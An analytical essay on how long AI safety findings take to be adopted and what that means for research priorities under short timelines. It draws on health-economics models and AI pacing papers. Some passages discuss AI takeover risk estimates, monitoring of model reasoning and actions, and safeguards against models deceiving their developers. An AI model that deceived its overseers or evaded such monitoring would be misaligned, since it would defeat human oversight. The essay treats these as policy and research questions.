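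The formula also assumes that companies eventually adopt every finding. If they adopt only a quarter of such findings, the 17% falls to about 4%.

### Fixed and variable lags

If adoption always takes L years, a result arrives in time with probability exp(−μ(r + L)). The table compares this probability with those for the variable lags above.

| Mean adoption lag | Variable lag | Fixed lag |
|---|---|---|
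| 5 years | 17% | 5% |
| 4 months | 52% | 51% |

For the same average lag, findings are more likely to arrive in time when the lag varies, because an unusually fast adoption raises the chance more than an unusually slow one lowers it. If companies adopt half of all findings after one year and half after nine, the mean lag is five years. The fast half have a 37% chance of arriving in time and the slow half have less than 1%, which averages to about 19%. A nine-year lag lowers the chance only slightly compared with a five-year lag, which would probably have been too slow anyway.

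Variability in the lag can also hurt a finding's chances of being used in time. If the decision is known to be exactly two years away and the research takes one year, one year is left for adoption. A fixed lag of five years is always too long, but an exponential lag with the same mean is under a year 18% of the time. A fixed lag of four months is always short enough, but an exponential lag with that mean is too long 5% of the time. Variable lags therefore help most when the typical lag is longer than the time left. In that situation, how often adoption is very fast is a better guide to a finding's chances than the average lag.

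### Benefits that build up over time

The value of many findings doesn't depend on a single decision. A safeguard against misuse can prevent harm for as long as a company uses it, so a lag removes only the benefits the safeguard would have brought during that time. If a safeguard will be useful for the next ten years and takes one year to research, a five-year lag leaves four years of benefit, while a four-month lag leaves almost nine.

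Health economists make the same adjustment when they value a clinical trial. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, adds up the patients who could benefit each year, giving less weight to later years. Analysts typically count patients over 5 to 15 years. Vervaart shortens that period by the length of the trial and the lag that follows, which includes analyzing the data, appraising the treatment, negotiating its price and updating guidelines.

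A result's value doesn't always fall in proportion to the delay. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* examined a possible trial of an alcohol program for people with HIV in East Africa. If the program ran for 20 years, perfect information about it was worth up to $14.8 million. If it ran for 10 years or 5, the information was worth nothing at any of the recommended values for a year of healthy life, because no result would have changed the best decision.

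Delay can also make a less accurate study the better choice. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of testing a hypothetical chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. Controls would take two years to put in place after either test. The regulator in the example acts only when confident that the risk exceeds a set limit.

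| | Rough test | Precise test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to results | 1 year | 5 years |
| Cost of testing | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Value if results were immediate | $31.4 billion | $36.7 billion |
| Value after the delay | $28.9 billion | $23.1 billion |

For a regulator that instead weighs the cost of controls against their health benefits, waiting for the precise test was about $2.3 billion worse than acting immediately without any test. But when the first regulator knew more about the chemical's toxicity at the start, the precise test was worth more than the rough one despite the delay. An early result that can't settle the question may not change anything.

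### Results that go out of date

A result can also lose its value while people wait to use it. *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful* gives the example of a review of using zidovudine, an early HIV drug, on its own. The question was extremely relevant when work began in 1993 and still important when a journal accepted the review in late 1994. By the time the journal published it in mid-1995, much more effective drug combinations had appeared and the question no longer mattered.

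The timing model can include this by letting results go out of date at a rate of δ per year once the research is finished. Adoption must now come before both the decision and the expiry date, so the chance becomes

exp(−μr) × λ / (λ + μ + δ)

If results last two years on average, δ is 0.5. The chance falls from 17% to 10% with the five-year mean lag, and from 52% to 45% with the four-month lag. The drop is proportionally larger with the longer lag because the result has more time to expire. These figures assume that a result adopted in time keeps its value. If it must also be valid on the day of the decision, the chances halve to 5% and 23%.

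Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, criticize the usual practice of assuming that research stays useful for a fixed number of years. They treat that number as a stand-in for future changes in technology, prices and evidence. When they model those changes directly, the value of information about the whole decision can rise or fall over time, but the value of the particular facts that current research can establish tends to fall. In AI safety, a question such as whether to release a model could become more important as models improve, while a test designed for today's models becomes less useful for answering it.

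### Partial adoption

So far, the model has treated adoption as a single event, but in practice some people change what they do and others don't. *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) separates the value of knowing more from the value of acting on what is known. It calculates the expected value of a treatment decision for the four combinations of current or perfect information and current or perfect use of the best treatment.

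For the obesity drug orlistat, about half of eligible British patients were receiving the treatment. The expected value per patient, with health gains converted into money, was:

| | Current information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | £82 | £82 |
| Perfect use | £163 | £187 |

Analysts normally assume that everyone will act on the result, which puts the value of perfect information at £24, the difference along the bottom row. The top row shows no gain because Fenwick and colleagues first assumed that information alone wouldn't change anyone's behavior. Getting the drug to every eligible patient without further research was worth £81.

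The relative value of better information and better use varied between treatments. Over the whole eligible population, perfect information about orlistat was worth at most £2.0 million and perfect use £6.8 million. For the flu drug zanamivir, which hardly anyone was receiving, the figures were closer, at £5.6 million and £6.6 million. For the removal of healthy wisdom teeth, more research was worth practically nothing because the evidence against the operation was already clear. But 80% of the patients concerned were still having it, and stopping it was worth £5.7 million.

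Fenwick and colleagues also allowed for research to influence practice. Research then had value if it led more people to use the better treatment. Its value could be negative if people misread the results, or if stronger evidence that a treatment works led doctors to use it more even though its benefit didn't justify its cost.

*Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) accounts for gradual adoption in estimating the value of a trial comparing two lung cancer drug combinations, each used by half of patients at the time. If every patient switched immediately to whichever proved better value, the trial would be worth £25 million. If use of the better combination instead rose by 5 percentage points a year, reaching 75% after five years, the trial would be worth £8 million. The £8 million figure depends heavily on the assumed rate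 of increase, which was based on discussions with experts.

In AI, gradual adoption mostly means that companies adopt a safeguard at different times, which may make partial adoption less valuable than it is in medicine. A patient who gets a better drug benefits whatever other patients take, but if one company's safeguard stops someone from misusing its model, that person can try another company's.

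### How far the assumptions hold

Many decisions can be revised, in which case a late result still has some value. Suppose that half of a result's value can be recovered after the original decision. The result then keeps 59% of its full value with the five-year mean lag and 76% with the four-month lag, compared with 17% and 52% when the decision is final. The advantage of the shorter lag falls from 35 percentage points to 17.

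Decision makers can sometimes keep a decision open. Chalkidou, Lord and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based decision making*, argue that it can make sense to pay for a promising treatment only within research studies, if the value of keeping options open outweighs the loss from delaying wider use. Vervaart considers waiting more attractive when a decision would be difficult or expensive to reverse, or when approving a treatment would make further research less likely. Publishing a model's weights is also hard to reverse.

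Adoption may also speed up as a decision approaches. Suppose the decision is exactly two years away and the research takes one. For the first nine months after the research ends, adoption happens at the slow rate, with a mean lag of five years. In the last three months, deadline pressure raises it to the fast rate, with a mean lag of four months. The chance of adoption before the decision is then 59%, compared with 18% if the rate stayed slow. OpenAI announced sycophancy tests within days of a public failure, which suggests that such jumps happen. However, a deadline could also slow adoption if staff have no time to test anything new.

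The lag and the time to the decision may not be independent either. If AI progress speeds up, decisions may come sooner. Labs may also adopt findings faster because AI does more of the engineering, or competition may make them less willing to stop and add safeguards. Suppose the mean time to the decision is equally likely to be one year or three, and the mean lag is equally likely to be four months or five years.

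| How the lag relates to the decision | Chance if the decision is near | Chance if it is distant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 17% | 46% | 31% |
| Short lags when the decision is near | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| Long lags when the decision is near | 6% | 64% | 35% |

The averages are fairly similar, but research is more than four times as likely to influence a near decision in the second row as in the third. The average would therefore mislead anyone who cares most about near decisions, because it is highest where research is least likely to arrive in time for them.

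### Delay in models of AI pacing

Some economists have begun to formally model AI pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast companies develop more capable AI. Three November 2026 papers by the economist Li Gan include safety research in their models, but none includes a lag between producing a safety finding and using it.

The implementation delay in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is a different lag, the time a country needs to restart AI development after catching a rival breaking an agreement to pause. The leading country stays ahead if detection and restarting together take less time than the rival needs to catch up. This condition has the same form as the requirement that r + L be less than D.

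The main numerical example sets the implementation delay to zero. The rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 8.6 months a year later, because its computing power keeps growing. Cooperation is possible as long as the leading country has at least 6.9 months to respond, which it does until month 18.9 of the pause. With the other assumptions unchanged, a restart delay of three months would end cooperation before month 12, and one of more than about five months would rule it out from the start.

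A different part of the models leaves out the lag from research to use. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. The models assume that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, both numbers taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the monthly danger is multiplied by exp(−S), so a finding reduces the danger as soon as researchers make it.

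At the rate of research in Gan's scenario, a year of work cuts the danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. If findings took three months to reach the models in use, the danger at any given moment would be about 1.3 times as high as without a lag, and if they took 12 months, about 2.8 times as high. These multiples can't simply be applied to the 75%, because Gan chose the model's other values to produce that figure, and adding a lag would mean choosing those values again.

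A lag would also make some safety promises harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can cap the monthly danger without delaying any advance by more than a year. In the scenario, safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57. That would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, so safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If findings took four months to reach models, only 26 months of research would count and the minimum would rise to 66%. With a lag of more than 12.8 months, the regulator couldn't keep both promises even if research were as productive as assumed. The paper uses the term "R&D-model lag" for something different, a proposed rule that would make companies do their research with older models.

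Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that it is usually better to do more of the safety research early in the takeoff period, when it can protect against more of the danger. An adoption lag would strengthen this conclusion. In the pause-agreement paper's version of the scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. With a three-month lag, nothing researchers discovered during those months would reach a model before the takeoff period ended.

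Leaving out the lag is a reasonable simplification when a lab applies its own findings within weeks, especially if AI does much of the work, but it is much less reasonable when the findings come from a university, a competitor or a regulator.

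## Which research can still inform decisions that are close?

Research that starts in December 2026 can still influence several decisions due within two years. How much time it has depends mainly on who must act on the findings. A company can use its own finding within months, but a finding that needs a new standard or institution would probably come too late for every decision now scheduled.

### Decisions with dates

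The table counts months from early December 2026.

| Date | Decision or event | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The current US Congress ends, and the bills it has not passed lapse | 1 |
| From 2027 | California officials review every year which models the state's law covers | Recurring |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 leaders meet in Manchester | 12 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 12 |
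| Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | AI automates software engineering at a leading company (two forecasters' medians) | About 18 to 42 |
| 2 August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk systems built into products apply | 20 |

The EU has already postponed its two dates once. Companies revise their safety frameworks at different times, but California requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year.

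In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws.

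Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit's dates. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

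The compact may not happen. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) notes that the White House opposes global governance of AI, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico story, calls the timetable extremely tight. Officials usually negotiate such texts before leaders arrive, so research would have to reach those officials well before November.

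The AI Futures Project's forecasts in the table are for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In a later update, the project said its timelines had shortened slightly.

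Automating all AI research would take longer than automating its software engineering, because research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting them. Two forecasters from one group can't represent the full range of expert opinion. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares strategies for scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, but it doesn't present these dates as predictions.

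### Four routes to a decision

To be in use by June 2028, around Kokotajlo's median, a finding has to be ready early enough to leave time for adoption. The last column of this table shows roughly how early that is, calculated as June 2028 minus the adoption lag in the closest known case.

| Route | Closest evidence on the lag | Finding must be ready by |
|---|---|---|
| A lab applies its own finding in training | 3 to 9 months (Constitutional AI and InstructGPT) | September 2027 to March 2028 |
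| A company turns mostly outside research into a release test | At least 18 to 28 months (sycophancy) | February to December 2026 |
| A legislature puts a recommendation into an open bill | About 7 months from expert report to legal duties (SB 53) | November 2027 |
| A standards body agrees on a new standard | 4 to 5 years (AI risk management) | June 2023 to June 2024 |

Each row is based on one or two cases, so the dates are rough. By these dates, a lab's own researchers may have another year to produce something useful, but an outsider whose work spreads as slowly as the sycophancy papers did needs to have finished already.

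Outside researchers can get a finding used sooner by making it easy to check, which probably helped direct preference optimization reach a company in under two years. Publishing their data and code and testing their method on several models saves a company some of the work of repeating the research.

A finished test can reach a company faster if an evaluator already works there. A researcher could offer the test to METR's team at Anthropic or to one of the groups at OpenAI instead of waiting for the company to build its own. The test would then produce a result quickly, but the company would still have to decide how to respond.

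Many of the tests that policymakers want don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a blueprint for federal AI rules published by OpenAI and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods nobody has developed. It argues that the requirements have to be met in sequence and have prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. Research on those methods could determine whether such rules work, even if it comes too late to influence their wording.

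Suggested wording can get into a bill very quickly while a draft is open for comment. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of a broader bill in June 2026 so that experts and the public could help "strengthen the legislation before it is formally introduced", as Gizmodo quotes them. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that they had narrowed the draft's override of state laws and sharpened its provisions on audits and reporting. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill.

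Seven weeks is too short for most studies, so researchers who want to influence a draft need their definitions and evidence ready before it appears. It's also unclear whether research caused any of the changes, since companies and advocacy groups commented too. If Congress passes the bill, a new Commerce Department official would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and auditors, which would give slower research a second chance to influence the rules.

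Work that needs a new field or institution is the least likely to inform decisions that are close. For example, auditors can't yet rule out that a company is deceiving them, and an international body to check compliance with a pause in AI development would need both technology and a treaty. Even RLHF, whose inventors worked at the company that used it, took 65 months to go from simulated robots to a product. Supporters of work that needs a new field or institution therefore need another reason to start now, such as believing that the critical decisions are more than five years away or that AI will finish the research.

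### Should researchers use the ideas they have?

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that forecasts of transformative AI should rarely affect what alignment researchers work on. He estimated that at any given time, it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best current idea. If takeoff (the rapid progress that could follow once AI does AI research) is further away than that, he argued, researchers should keep improving their basic understanding and looking for better ideas. So it matters whether takeoff could come within 18 months, but the difference between 10 years and 100 hardly matters. For recruiting and training new researchers, he put the relevant period at about five years.

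Wentworth based the 18 months on how long complicated software projects usually take. He thought the true figure was probably under six months but allowed for people's tendency to underestimate. He wrote that when a project takes longer than 18 months, the engineers have usually run into an unsolved research problem or work in a dysfunctional organization.

This estimate covers the engineering and assumes that the company wants the result. It fits the known lags of three to nine months for a lab's own findings well, but it leaves out the time it takes to persuade the company to use findings from outside. A sycophancy test was not hard to engineer, but OpenAI announced one only 18 months after researchers had found sycophancy in its models.

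One commenter replied that if takeoff may be near, researchers should work on shortening the 18 months. Paying engineers to build the best current idea into commercial models might be a waste if takeoff is decades away but very important if it is close. Wentworth answered that he had said timelines do matter on very short timescales. Asked about a five-year deployment, he said he would then care a little about the difference between timelines of 10 and 100 years.

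By Wentworth's criterion, forecasts matter more now than they did in 2022, when he could say that most forecasters were very confident that takeoff would not come within 18 months. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is now about 18 months away, and in some economic models that milestone is the beginning of takeoff. Someone who accepts both Wentworth's argument and Kokotajlo's forecast should already be putting substantial effort into deploying existing ideas.

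One published plan assumes that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027, that alignment research will produce no major breakthrough before then, and that companies won't accept a delay of more than three months. Under the plan, companies would at a minimum have to protect their models' weights from theft and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't secretly working against them.

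The plan's priorities mostly extend existing methods. Companies would keep models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitor both the reasoning and the actions, and add safeguards that work even if a model is trying to deceive its developers. They would also improve dangerous-capability evaluations and study deception in much more depth. Interpretability and other fundamental research rank lower because they are too risky to rely on in the time available. Security work has to start early because some measures take years to build.

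Critics pointed out that this plan assumes governments will not act in time, and so leaves out work that could make them act. Some also objected that it exaggerated the risk of disaster if a company omitted any one essential measure. The plan's author agreed, and said that omitting one would mean taking more risk than humanity should accept. Even the simpler measures need careful execution, as Anthropic showed when it accidentally trained on its models' reasoning.

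### Leaving work for AI

Some alignment research has little hope of practical use for decades if only humans work on it. An example is agent foundations, which tries to work out mathematically what an agent is and how it should reason. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that such work is still worthwhile if takeoff is near, because AIs may be able to continue it, and people can direct them better if they already understand the subject. An incomplete theory could serve as a prompt for a future AI. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

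Replying to Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic objected that someone has to decide to have AI researchers pursue the idea. If a lab's leaders don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce is unlikely to work on it, and the human effort will probably have been wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers with long-term ideas should focus on building credibility and agreement about how their work would help.

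Wentworth disagreed, arguing that anyone can already use nearly the best models for their own research and will still be able to as long as one leading company keeps selling access. Lucas Teixeira replied that once AI can automate research, labs will use more of their computing power for their own projects than they sell to the public, and outsiders won't be able to compete. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their most capable models because they could be misused or because using them internally is more profitable. If progress also accelerates, a public model that is 90 days old could be far less capable than the one inside the lab.

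AI could help an independent researcher finish a theory in months instead of decades, but even if Wentworth is right about access, a lab would still have to notice the theory, test it and use it. A lab's own AI researchers would produce results for people who can apply them directly. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for ideas that labs already take seriously or could test with little effort.

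Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, estimated that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from monitoring current models and from policy, and a flawed theory could mislead the AIs that inherit it. He also suspected that theorists find Nesov's argument attractive because it justifies what they already do. The factor of ten is a guess, and even if it were correct, it wouldn't settle what each person should work on, because some theorists may be much better at theory than at monitoring or policy.

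The prospect of better AI can be a reason to delay work that is mainly engineering. Jurkovic suggested postponing such projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other work. Another argument, from 2025, relies on an analogy with space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because propulsion will have improved. The suggestion is to assume that coding time halves every year, and to ask why a project should happen now rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

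The comparison with a probe is misleading in one respect, because researchers can switch to better tools mid-project. Suppose a project needs 12 months of engineering with today's tools, and the speed of engineering doubles steadily every year. If the team starts now, it will finish in about 9 months. If it waits a year, it will need only about 5 months of work but will finish about 17 months from now. Waiting therefore saves about 4 months of work but delays the result by about 8 months. A team hoping to inform the Manchester summit should start immediately, but if nobody can use the result before 2029, the team could spend the year on something else.

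Some work has to happen early regardless of how much engineering it takes. Ideas take time to spread among researchers and officials, so a new research agenda or a demonstration meant to persuade policymakers loses much of its value if it comes late.

### Which timeline to plan for

People often argue that safety work matters most if transformative AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater. Forethought replies that a longer wait would give the field time to grow and understand the problem better. It distinguishes each timeline's probability from its "leverage", the impact a person can expect to have if that timeline is correct.

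Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of the note's contributors estimated the value of a future without a takeover, accounting for dangers such as extreme concentration of power. One put it 29% higher if full automation of AI research comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, and the other put it 54% higher. By these estimates, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

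Adoption lags raise that bar. If a finding had a 50% chance of reaching a lab in time in the 2027 scenario and was certain to reach it in the 2035 scenario, it would have to reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 points when adopted. Forethought's original bar still applies to someone whose work a lab would use immediately.

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion. It thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may have the most leverage on short timelines, partly because the safety community now has close ties to the leading labs. It says funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, since new organizations need time to spend large sums well. For efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it favors timelines of more than ten years. These conclusions are tentative, and the contributors say they could have valued the short-timeline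 future most if they had made their estimates on a different day.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

In July 2026, the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk argued that AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of political will, not a lack of research. The writer disclosed that this job creates a conflict of interest and told readers to discount the argument accordingly.

It starts from measures that companies and governments already know about but have not adopted, such as mandatory DNA screening and the better practices in SaferAI's scores. Companies under competitive pressure won't adopt enough of these voluntarily, so governments have to require them. Officials will do that only if they believe the danger is serious, and most have never had a proper conversation about it. By the author's count, 40 members of Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed human-level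 AI or loss of control. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the author would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% with roughly today's effort and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement, and later raised the 7% figure to about 19%. These are one researcher's judgments, and part of the reduction would come from more time for technical work.

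Opponents worry that acting now could lock in bad rules or make AI safety a partisan issue, and that researchers who become advocates may lose their reputation for neutrality. Some expect political will to rise by itself after a visible disaster, which would make verification methods the main constraint. Others think that officials have heard the argument and rejected it. The author replies that a crisis leads to good rules only if officials already understand what it means. The author also concedes that a single meeting achieves almost nothing, and cites research finding that ten-minute doorstep conversations changed voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

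The evidence on lags suggests that more political will could shorten the delays in DNA screening and internal audit, where the methods already exist. Political will would not be enough to produce reliable audits of frontier models today, because the methods for those don't exist, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how long the lag is. Wentworth's advice to keep looking for better ideas depends on deployment taking 18 months or less. If five years were normal, researchers would have to commit to their best ideas much earlier. The known cases include lags of both lengths, and too few involve outside research to show which is typical.

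People also disagree about who controls adoption. Jurkovic thinks lab leaders do, in which case researchers should work at labs or earn those leaders' respect. If governments can force companies to act, advocacy and legislative drafting become more valuable. At present, labs control almost everything about how they train their models, but laws increasingly determine what they must disclose, so who controls adoption may depend on whether the proposal is a training method or a reporting rule.

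The question with the least evidence is whether AI will shorten research more than adoption. Suppose a project takes 12 months and its adoption another 12. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to 15. Even if the research took no time, adoption would still take 12 months. AI could also speed up parts of adoption, such as repeating an outside experiment on a company's own model. It will probably do less to speed up a vote, a public consultation or an argument among executives about delaying a launch.

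AI may also bring the decisions closer. If it sped up AI development fourfold too, a decision expected in 24 months would come in 6. The research in this example would be finished 3 months before the decision, but adoption would still take 12 months, so companies would start using it 9 months too late.
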